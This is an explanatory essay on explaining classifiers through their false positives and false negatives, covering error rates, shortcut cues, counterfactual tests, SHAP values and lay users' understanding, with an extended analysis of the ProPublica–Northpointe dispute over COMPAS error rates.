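# Explaining classifiers by their false positives and false negatives, and what non-experts can learn from it

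## False positives, false negatives and what they can explain

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. The simplest kind has two categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or fracture or no fracture for an X-ray. Most classifiers today learn their rule from labelled examples, and the learned rule can consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Explainable AI is the field that tries to solve this problem, and one approach is to study a classifier's mistakes. A classifier with two categories can make only two kinds of mistake. Judged by the true label, a false positive is a case that the classifier flags but should not, and a false negative is a case that it should flag but does not.

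Techniques that start from false positives and false negatives have no agreed name. Some only count the errors, while others group them or compare the inputs that led to wrong decisions with those that led to right ones. These techniques look attractive for people without technical training because anyone can recognise a wrong answer without reading the model's weights, which hardly anyone can do. It is harder to tell how much a wrong answer reveals about the model that produced it.

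### Counting the errors

Suppose that a clinic runs a classifier on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a certain condition. The share of all cases that are truly positive, here 10%, is the base rate. The classifier gives each person a score and flags everyone whose score is above a cut-off, the threshold. At the clinic's current threshold it flags 150 people, 80 of them rightly. The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table of the resulting counts:

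| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 80 (correct flags) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Does not have it | 70 (false positives) | 830 (correct non-flags) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Most of the figures people quote about classifiers are fractions calculated from this table. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags, which is 70/900, or 7.8%. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it misses, which is 20/100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which is 80/150, or 53%.

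These are easy to confuse because the same 70 people make up 7.8% of the healthy and 47% of the flagged. A healthy person has a 7.8% chance of being flagged, but once someone has been flagged, the chance that it is a false alarm is 47%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, even if both of the classifier's error rates stay the same. In a population where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, it would flag 8 of those 10 and 77 of the other 990, so precision would drop from 53% to about 9%. Overall accuracy can mislead too. The classifier classifies 91% of the original 1,000 people correctly, but a program that flags nobody would get 90%.

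Now raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 80 people, 60 of them rightly.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 60 |
| False positives | 70 | 20 |
| False negatives | 20 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| Precision | 53% | 75% |

The clinic now has 50 fewer false positives and 20 more false negatives. Accuracy has risen to 94%, but it counts both kinds of error equally. If a missed case does more than two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm, the clinic has made things worse. With the scores fixed, raising the threshold never adds a flag, so false positives can't increase and false negatives can't decrease.

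The 20 people whom the classifier newly misses have the same scores as before. If one of them asks why they were missed, a large part of the explanation is that somebody moved the cut-off.

### How often, on which cases, and why

A model's errors can help show how often it fails, on which cases, and why. Each of these questions needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

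A confusion matrix is enough to show how often a model fails if the sample resembles the people the classifier will be used on and the labels are correct. Neither condition is guaranteed. The "true" label is usually what someone recorded, so if a doctor missed the condition and the classifier detected it, the table counts a false positive. The 20% false negative rate above is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 ill people, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%.

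To find out which cases a model fails on, we need the individual cases, some description of each, and the correct decisions as well as the wrong ones. Suppose that 12 of the 20 missed patients are over seventy. We can't tell from this alone whether the classifier does worse on older patients, because that depends on how many of the 100 ill people are over seventy. If 60 are, the classifier misses 12 of 60 older patients and 8 of 40 younger ones, which is 20% of each group. If only 30 are, it misses 40% of the older patients and 11% of the younger ones. The older patients then form an error slice, which is a group of cases with something in common on which the model does worse than on average.

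Explaining why a classifier made an error requires knowing what it would have done in different circumstances. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual query as a question about how the output would have differed under an alternative intervention, given what was observed and with other outside factors held fixed. Saying that the classifier missed a patient *because* she is over seventy means that it would have flagged her if she had been younger and everything else had stayed the same. Error counts can't show this, even when broken down by age, because older patients might tend to have blurrier scans, and the blur could be what caused the error.

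### Faithfulness, and why identical errors settle nothing

Faithfulness is the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept separate. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge in this situation.

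They also argue that people's judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model. Evaluators should not rely on the correct labels either, because a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. This second point is important in error analysis, where the faithful explanation of a false positive may be silly, and a sensible-sounding explanation of a silly decision should raise suspicion.

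*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they assess the faithfulness of explanations through proxies that rest on differing assumptions. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They describe this assumption but do not defend it.

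That assumption is false on a finite set of test cases, as a small example shows. Suppose the test patients with a certain shadow on their scans are exactly those who were scanned on the hospital's old machine. Model A flags patients with the shadow. Model B ignores the shadow and flags everyone from the old machine. The two models give the same answer for every test patient, so they have the same confusion matrix and the same patients among their false positives and false negatives. Someone studying the errors therefore cannot tell A from B, even with ten times as many patients from the same hospital.

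In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built this situation on purpose. Each of their images shows three handwritten digits in coloured ink. A digit of 5 or more counts as large. A small first digit selects the left of the other two digits, and a large one selects the right. The correct output is whether the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits were near red and small ones near green. Ordinary image classifiers trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on fresh images of the same sort. The researchers then edited single digits, either recolouring them or replacing them with a digit of the other size. The edits showed that the classifiers had learned the colours. They disagreed with the rule based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits, exactly as often as a rule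 based purely on colour does.

The paper adds a theorem about methods that only observe. For any such method, some model consistent with the observations will make it wrong by at least a fixed amount, and more data of the same kind does not shrink that amount. The paper is a preprint on an artificial task, and its authors disclose that they used generative AI to help with the proofs. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the theorem and requires only two features that always occur together.

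### What can tell two features apart

The remedy is to find cases where shape and colour indicate different labels. In the digits experiment, the classifiers' disagreement with the shape rule fell to 3% when one training digit in ten had a random colour, because relying on colour now caused errors on the training data. Such cases can also be used to test whether a classifier relies on colour.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained neural networks on images where colour, shape and size always went together, so that any one of them was enough to identify the category. They then tested the networks on mismatched images. For example, a small blue triangle might have the size of category 1, the shape of category 2 and the colour of category 3, so the network's output shows which cue it used. All three network designs they tried relied on colour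 almost without exception, and in two of them accuracy on the other cues was about one in three, which is chance. When a network gets every shape wrong in exactly the way that colour predicts, its errors do explain a lot about why it chose those categories, but only because the researchers made colour and shape disagree.

Real data often contain a few such cases already. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that looks for them first. It takes the examples where a suspicious cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label there more often than where the cue is absent. In the clinic, one would look only at the 900 healthy people. If 100 of them came from the old machine and the classifier flagged 30 of those and 40 of the other 800, the false positive rates would be 30% and 5%. That would be a good reason to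 suspect that the classifier relies on the machine, though the two groups of patients might differ in some other way. The method therefore uses this comparison to screen cues, then tests the remaining ones with counterfactual examples.

More deliberate versions are called stress tests, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines as evaluations that probe a model's outputs on specifically designed inputs. If no suitable case exists, one can be made by changing the suspected feature and rerunning the model.

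In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each was trained on data with a different strength of artificial correlation between effusion and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They then used an image generator to redraw each X-ray as if it had been taken from the other direction. This flipped 11% of predictions when there was no artificial correlation and 47% when it was strongest. On real images, all ten classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on a standard accuracy measure, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one.

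When the authors tested their generator, a separate classifier recovered the original effusion status from only about 73% of the X-rays with a changed view, so some flips may come from accidental changes to the lungs. The steady rise from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

Intervention can separate only the explanations that somebody thought to compare. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity went together, the networks tended to classify by ethnicity. But none of the three cues accounted for the networks' perfect score on the matched photographs, so the networks were probably using something that nobody had labelled.

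The same problem arises when researchers intervene inside a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a model copies its input into two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. The explanations "it works through A" and "it works through B" both fit every output. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so B can't be the whole explanation. Doing the same to B shows that A can't be either. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when the true mechanism isn't among the candidate explanations, using networks that included some that bypassed a component every candidate relied on. In their widest search with interventions on that component, 97% of runs ended in a void guarantee, because the procedure looked only for disagreement among the candidates and the candidates agreed. Twenty further interventions, chosen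 at random, exposed 69% of the void guarantees. An auditor who has confirmed a favourite explanation would do well to try some interventions chosen without regard to it.

### Feature attribution and SHAP values

A feature attribution is a number for each input feature that says how much it pushed the model's score up or down in a particular case. The best-known kind is the SHAP value, which borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, and the results satisfy an additivity formula:

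score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i. For a linear model, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) sets out, each φᵢ is simply the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

When features interact, a feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so it is averaged over the possible orders. For example, a model might give a score of 0.9 to patients with both fever and a cough and 0.1 to everyone else. If half of all patients have each symptom, independently, the average score is 0.3. For a patient with both symptoms, learning of the fever first raises the expected score from 0.3 to 0.5, and learning of the cough then raises it to 0.9. Fever therefore contributes 0.2 if it comes first and, by symmetry, 0.4 if it comes second,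 which averages to 0.3. The cough also contributes 0.3 on average. Adding both contributions to the average score gives the patient's score, 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9. Additivity holds because, in any order, the steps start at the average score and end at the actual one.

To calculate the expected score when the cough is unknown, one has to choose how to fill it in, and there are two main ways. The interventional version draws the missing features from the population regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version draws them from cases with similar values for the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two versions give the same result only when the features are independent, and that the difference can be large when they are correlated.

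*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example of this. A model's score is simply the feature x₁, which equals 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest. The model ignores a second feature, x₂, that tends to match x₁. If the two match 90% of the time, then in a case where both are 1, the interventional values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2, because knowing x₂ helps one guess x₁. Both pairs add up to 0.5, so additivity is no evidence that an attribution is faithful. If the two features always match, the conditional values become 0.25 each, and they would be the same for a model that used only x₂, so they cannot show which feature a model uses.

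Interventional values avoid the problem because they intervene on the model's inputs, running it on combinations that don't appear in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious issue, since a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may have little to do with its ordinary behaviour. Conditional values, however, require a further model of how the features relate. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the use. The interventional version seems the right default for faithfulness, which is about what the model computes. Readers can't tell which version a chart of SHAP values uses unless it is labelled.

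SHAP values explain a classifier's score. Their calculation doesn't use the true label, so they are the same whether the resulting flag was right or wrong. A feature that pushed a false positive over the threshold may have done the same for many correct flags, so explaining an error with SHAP values requires comparing false positives with correct flags.

### What lay users and auditors want, and how to tell whether they got it

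A lay user is a person without training in machine learning who uses a classifier's output or is subject to it. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe engineers who give such users a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have been transparent. The decision-maker, however, wants to know why one variable counts for more than another, how the prediction would change under some feasible intervention, and whether the data sources are trustworthy in all conditions. The first two questions concern the reasons for a prediction, which a ranked list does not give.

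People subject to the classifier mostly want to know about their own case. A flagged patient wants to know how likely the flag is to be wrong (47% at the lower threshold, 25% at the higher one) and what in her case produced it. An unflagged patient might want to know what share of unflagged people have the condition (2.4% at the lower threshold, 4.3% at the higher one).

An auditor is someone with access to the model's data or outputs who has to find out where and why it fails. An explanation for one patient is of limited use for that. Auditors need error rates by group, the underlying cases and, ideally, permission to run the model on edited inputs. Without that permission, they depend on mismatched cases happening to appear in the data.

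There are three common ways to measure whether somebody has understood an explanation. Factual questions, such as "of the people flagged, how many do not have the condition?", test whether a person can read what is on the page. In a simulation test, people predict what the model will do on a new case. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a form called forward simulation, where people get the input and the explanation but no access to the model. In self-report, people say how well they understand or how much they trust the system. Self-report is the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence, because a plausible explanation can raise confidence even if it is not faithful to the model.

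Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting wrong answers, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did.

Simulation tests have a related weakness. At the clinic's lower threshold, a participant who can recognise the condition but knows nothing about the classifier can predict 910 of its 1,000 decisions correctly by always guessing that it will be right, and will be wrong only on its 90 errors. A simulation test that draws its cases at random therefore mostly measures whether people know the right answer. A test of whether they understand the classifier has to include many of its mistakes. Even then, a participant who believes that the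 classifier relies on the shadow, when it actually relies on the machine, will predict every decision correctly unless the test includes patients with one and not the other.

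## The COMPAS risk score: error rates as a public explanation

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that judges consult to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, COMPAS had assessed more than a million people since its launch in 1998. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so neither defendants nor ProPublica could find out what had produced a high score. But ProPublica could check who went on to reoffend, and it explained COMPAS to the public by the program's mistakes about Black and white defendants.

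### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial and searched public records up to April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%.

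COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted any score above 4 as a flag, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. It counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The true label is therefore a record of arrests, so a flagged person who commits a burglary but is never arrested counts as a false positive.

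For 7,214 people the reporters had two years of records. These are the counts for the Black and white defendants among them, with the rates that follow from the counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged and reoffended (correct flags) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
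| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. It missed white reoffenders 1.7 times as often as Black reoffenders. The gap in false positives remained when medium scores were excluded and only scores of 8 and above counted as flags, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

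As an audit this was cheap and effective. It needed a list of scores and a list of arrests, and Northpointe's cooperation was unnecessary.

### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument was that the score's precision was similar for Black and white defendants. About 60% of those flagged in each group reoffended, so a flag meant much the same thing for both groups. According to ProPublica, the company considered the wrong predictions to be of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", and the difference in error rates to be a natural consequence of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different scores.

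The company's argument has some merit. A judge looking at a score doesn't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so an error rate calculated only among people who did not reoffend is little help in deciding the case. Some researchers also sided with the company. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased.

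ProPublica stood by its findings and replied that defendants and judges have different concerns. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being labeled a future criminal, which was 45% for Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from a defendant's. ProPublica added that among Black defendants, COMPAS had flagged 59% and 51% reoffended, while among white defendants, it had flagged 35% and 39% reoffended.

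The data also contained a mistake that neither side mentioned in this exchange. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many reoffenders. With a correct cut-off on the screening date, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. This has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, but precision depends on the base rate, as in the clinic example. If the overall error rates stay at 32% and 37% while the base rate drops to 36.2%, precision falls from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore affected precision, the kind of figure Northpointe relied on, more than ProPublica's error rates, although precision could still be similar in both groups after the correction.

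Base rates also change without anyone making a mistake. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study at a New Mexico jail, says the tool needs continual revalidation because offender populations change over time.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe used the same table, and neither miscalculated its main figures. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the equation that connects those figures. The equation takes only a few steps to derive.

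Take a group in which a share p reoffends. The tool catches all of these except the false negatives, so correct flags make up p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives. With a precision of 0.6, for example, there are 0.4/0.6, or two false positives for every three correct flags. Multiplying the two expressions gives the false positives as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, turns this into the false positive rate:

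false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal. The first factor is not, unless the base rates are equal too. Suppose that precision is 0.6 and the false negative rate 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
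|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| False positives (two for every three correct flags) | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A higher base rate of reoffending means more correct flags. If precision is equal, false positives increase in the same proportion, and they are spread over fewer non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is higher. This calculation doesn't depend on race, the questions on a form or how the program was written.

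One could instead require equal error rates. If the false positive rate were 30% in both groups and the false negative rate stayed at 40%, the tool would wrongly flag 150 people in the first group and 210 in the second. Precision would then be 67% in the first group and 46% in the second, so a judge would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. Northpointe could no longer defend the tool by citing similar precision across groups, and ProPublica could no longer report unequal error rates. A tool with no false positives would satisfy both sides, but no such tool exists for predicting crime.

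Chouldechova concludes that the differences in error rates are a direct consequence of using a tool with equal precision on groups with different base rates. This explains why there was a gap in Broward County, but only partly explains why the false positive rates were 21 points apart. The size of the gap also depends on the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. With the actual figures in the equation, the Black false positive rate is 1.9 times the white one. The base rates contribute a factor of 1.63 to this ratio, and the different shares of reoffenders flagged contribute 1.38. Precision was slightly higher for Black defendants, which narrows the gap by contributing a factor of 0.85. If COMPAS had also flagged 72% of white reoffenders, at an unchanged precision of 59%, the white false positive rate would have been 32%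 instead of 23%.

The gap in false positive rates can do harm even when the score is equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added twelve months, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve an extra 5.4 months on average, and white defendants 2.8. This policy is hypothetical, and if a flag brought help instead of punishment, the same error rates would have the opposite effect. A fair error rate can't be determined by arithmetic alone, because it depends on how the score is used.

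### What the error rates left out

A defendant can't learn from these error rates why they got a 7. Before publication, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education and whether a defendant had a job, but did not disclose the calculations. Error rates are a poor substitute for those calculations. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that a model based only on a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Someone who knows only that the false positive rates were 45% and 23% therefore can't tell whether the program used information about jobs, friends and neighbourhoods, or only age.

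ProPublica also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others fixed, to predict who got a score above 4. Age was the strongest factor. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to score above 4. Black defendants were 45% more likely to do so than white defendants with the same sex, age band, criminal history and later reoffending.

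ProPublica's regression does not explain the COMPAS score, because it used the variables ProPublica had rather than the ones COMPAS used. It also sorted people into three age bands. If the Black defendants in a band are younger on average than the white ones, a regression of this kind can attribute to race a difference that is due to age. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's assumption about age was wrong and that its conclusion about race was therefore invalid.

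In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Dressel and Farid also built a linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it performed almost the same as COMPAS.

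equivant, the developer of COMPAS, objected to nearly all of this. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* said that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 Dressel and Farid had reported, and that the rest were questions about a defendant's needs. The company also suspected that they had built and tested their small model on the same data, which makes a model look better than it is. It welcomed the similar accuracy as further confirmation, by another method, that COMPAS predicts well.

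Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings.

Whoever is right about accuracy, the two-feature model is weak evidence about what COMPAS computes. Two programs that are each right 65% of the time can disagree about as many as 70% of defendants, if they make their mistakes on different people. Even complete agreement wouldn't prove that they use the same features, as the example of the old scanner showed. Dressel and Farid's result does support a practical argument, which Rudin and colleagues make from a longer list of studies. If a rule based on age and past crimes predicts as well as a secret formula, a court could use the rule instead, and everyone would know the reasons for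 its predictions.

Rudin and colleagues also made the most serious attempt to work out the formula. According to Northpointe's documentation, the underlying score is a weighted sum. A greater age and a later first arrest lower it, while higher values on several subscales, covering matters such as criminal history and work, raise it. If the documentation is right, the lowest score possible at any age belongs to people who have the minimum value on every subscale and whose first arrest is the current one. On a chart of scores against age, these people should lie along a straight line at the bottom edge.

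The researchers plotted the scores against age and found that the bottom edge of the plot wasn't straight, so COMPAS seems to depend on age in a more complicated way than its developer had stated. They fitted a curve to that edge and subtracted it from each person's score to see what remained after accounting for age. The remainder did not necessarily depend on race, except through race's association with age and criminal history.

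This is a much better test than comparing accuracy, because it checks a prediction from the documentation that could fail. It still relies on somebody having minimal subscales at most ages. The researchers could check that only in part, since they had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They admit that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. Jackson and Mendoza, writing for Northpointe, called the researchers' reading of the age formula an error, and Rudin, Wang and Coker replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

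Even the number of inputs remained in dispute, perhaps partly because the two sides counted differently. Rudin and colleagues describe the general score as a combination of two age variables and three subscales. That makes five inputs, close to equivant's six, but the three subscales draw on 26 questions. An auditor with permission to run COMPAS could enter the same questionnaire twice with different ages and quickly learn more about the effect of age than outsiders learned in four years.

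Secrecy also makes it hard for defendants to spot ordinary mistakes in their scores. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal histories and low scores, but couldn't tell whether somebody had mistyped an answer, the databases disagreed, or the formula had worked as intended. A defendant with a surprisingly high score can't tell either, and knowing the false positive rate for their group doesn't help them find a mistake in their own score.

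### Who could read the figures

The dispute was public, but following it required keeping the denominators apart, which was difficult even for the people who did the calculations. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of similarly scored white defendants. But the 45% is 805 out of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Those 805 were 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, and the corresponding figure for white defendants was 41%. Read literally, ProPublica's sentence means that flags were wrong far more often for Black defendants, but they were wrong slightly less often, as Northpointe had argued.

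The original article, *Machine Bias*, had a similar problem. It described the algorithm as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61% of the people it deemed likely to reoffend were arrested again. The 61% is the algorithm's precision. Flagging people by coin flip would give a precision equal to the base rate, which was 45% in this dataset rather than 50%.

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) used ProPublica's data to study how people without training interpret such figures. They interviewed seven people from non-technical university courses, none of whom had seen a confusion matrix before, and then surveyed 102 people online. Both groups answered questions using a standard confusion matrix, with cells labelled "true positive", "false positive" and so on.

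Labels such as "false positive" were the worst obstacle. All seven interviewees and 98% of survey participants had trouble with them. One interviewee knew that a positive result from a doctor is bad news, but couldn't tell whether "positive" here meant a high risk score or a new offence. The confusion is reasonable, since "positive" can refer to the prediction or to the outcome, and readers have to work out which from the "true" or "false" in front of it.

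The table's layout also confused people. In the survey, 54% of participants didn't know whether the table sorted defendants by outcome and then by label or the other way round, and 45% reported mixing up different levels of the table. One interviewee, when asked how many people the program had flagged who also reoffended, added up everyone it had flagged. Only about 10% of survey participants said they had trouble comparing quantities. One participant wanted whoever chose the format to be fired, and several blamed themselves for being slow.

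For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 483 responses after excluding people who were inattentive or already knew about confusion matrices. Each participant saw one of five displays, and all answered the same 11 questions. The first display was the standard table, and the second had the same layout with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used the plain labels in a tree diagram, a bar chart or a flow chart.

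Four of the questions only required finding a number, for example how many defendants in Group A had a high-risk label but did not reoffend. Four asked for comparisons or percentages. The last three, which the researchers call simulation questions, were about a new defendant who will not reoffend, and how likely the program is to label that person high risk. The average results for the standard table, the table with plain labels and the flow chart were:

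| | Standard table | Plain labels | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a number (of 4) | 2.75 | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Comparing (of 4) | 2.63 | 2.86 | 3.16 |
| Simulation (of 3) | 1.27 | 1.74 | 2.07 |
| All questions (of 11) | 6.65 | 8.18 | 8.91 |
| "Easy to understand" (1 to 7) | 2.91 | 5.12 | 4.76 |

Changing the table's wording but not its layout gained participants 1.54 correct answers and made the table feel much easier. The flow chart added another 0.73 correct answers, but participants did not find it easier than the relabelled table. They found it slightly harder, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this was because the format was unfamiliar. The bar chart helped only with the simulation questions, and the tree diagram did not help.

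People preferred the relabelled table but understood somewhat more with the flow chart, which is a good reason not to choose a display by asking people which one they like.

The plain labels helped least with the four comparison questions, where the gain of 0.23 was too small to distinguish from chance. Two of those questions matter most for the COMPAS dispute. One asks what percentage of non-reoffenders the program labelled high risk, which is ProPublica's figure. The other asks what percentage of people labelled high risk did not reoffend, which is the counterpart of Northpointe's. Shen and colleagues report only the total for all four questions, so it isn't clear how many people can tell these two percentages apart, even with the plain labels.

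The simulation questions were the hardest. Participants got 42% of them right with the standard table and 69% with the flow chart. But these questions are easier than the simulation tests described earlier, because they give no details about the new defendant, such as age, criminal record or job. Participants need only realise that the false positive rate from the table also applies to the next person, and someone could answer all three correctly without knowing what COMPAS looks at. Shen and colleagues warn that a confusion matrix alone is not enough to understand a model's performance. They also note that their participants were not representative of the public and that they tested only this one subject.

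*Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, by Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, gives some reason to doubt that technical training solves the problem. They tested Classee, a bar chart they had designed, on 18 people: six who worked with machine learning, six who worked with mathematics, and six who did neither. Within each group, two people used Classee, two used confusion matrices and two used ROC curves, a standard expert chart that plots the share of positives a classifier catches against its false positive rate at different thresholds.

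Classee shows counts instead of rates. One bar contains the people who are truly in the positive class, and a second bar contains everyone else. A horizontal line crosses both bars, and everyone the classifier flags is above it, so the false positives are the part of the second bar above the line.

Twelve of the 18 participants had difficulty with the terms, including some who worked with machine learning. Ten, from all three levels of expertise, had difficulty with the direction of errors, such as mixing up false positives and false negatives. One practitioner, whose job was to build and test classifiers, couldn't remember the formula for accuracy, and said it was the only measure clients ask for. The experts did much better at the tasks than with the terms. When there were only two categories, the machine learning and mathematics groups gave almost no wrong answers with any of the displays.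 The group with neither background made more mistakes, and was overconfident about them when using the confusion matrix. With Classee, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

ROC curves caused the same misunderstanding as ProPublica's reply. The charts label one axis "false positive rate", and users took this to mean a share of the positives, the people flagged. The name doesn't make clear that the denominator is everyone who is truly negative.

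The study had two people per combination of group and display, and the designers tested their own chart, so it can't show that Classee is better than a table. Shen and colleagues' much larger experiment found no overall advantage for bar charts over a table with plain labels, although their bar chart had a different design. The two studies agree more about what people find difficult. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues asked some questions twice with the same data and right answers, first in abstract terms ("which threshold produces the most false positives?") and then about a real use, such as choosing a threshold for detecting cancer cells. Participants worked hard to figure out what a false positive would be in each case, for example an intruder whom a security system lets in. Plain labels make that effort unnecessary, which may be why they helped so much in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

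Participants in the Classee study also asked whether the proportions would be the same in new data, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. No display of past errors could answer these questions, but they are the right ones to ask about COMPAS, because its precision changes with the base rate and a flag can mean either prison or a place on a support programme.

People who aren't given any figures seem to assume that algorithms make fewer errors than they do. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports that this is true of recidivism prediction as well, and that people would accept even fewer errors than they expect. To ask about COMPAS without technical terms, the researchers told people to imagine 100 offenders who really are at risk of reoffending, and asked how many the program would mistakenly assess as not at risk. By ProPublica's counts for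 Broward County, the answer is 37.

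## A cancer classifier: comparing the features behind missed and caught cases

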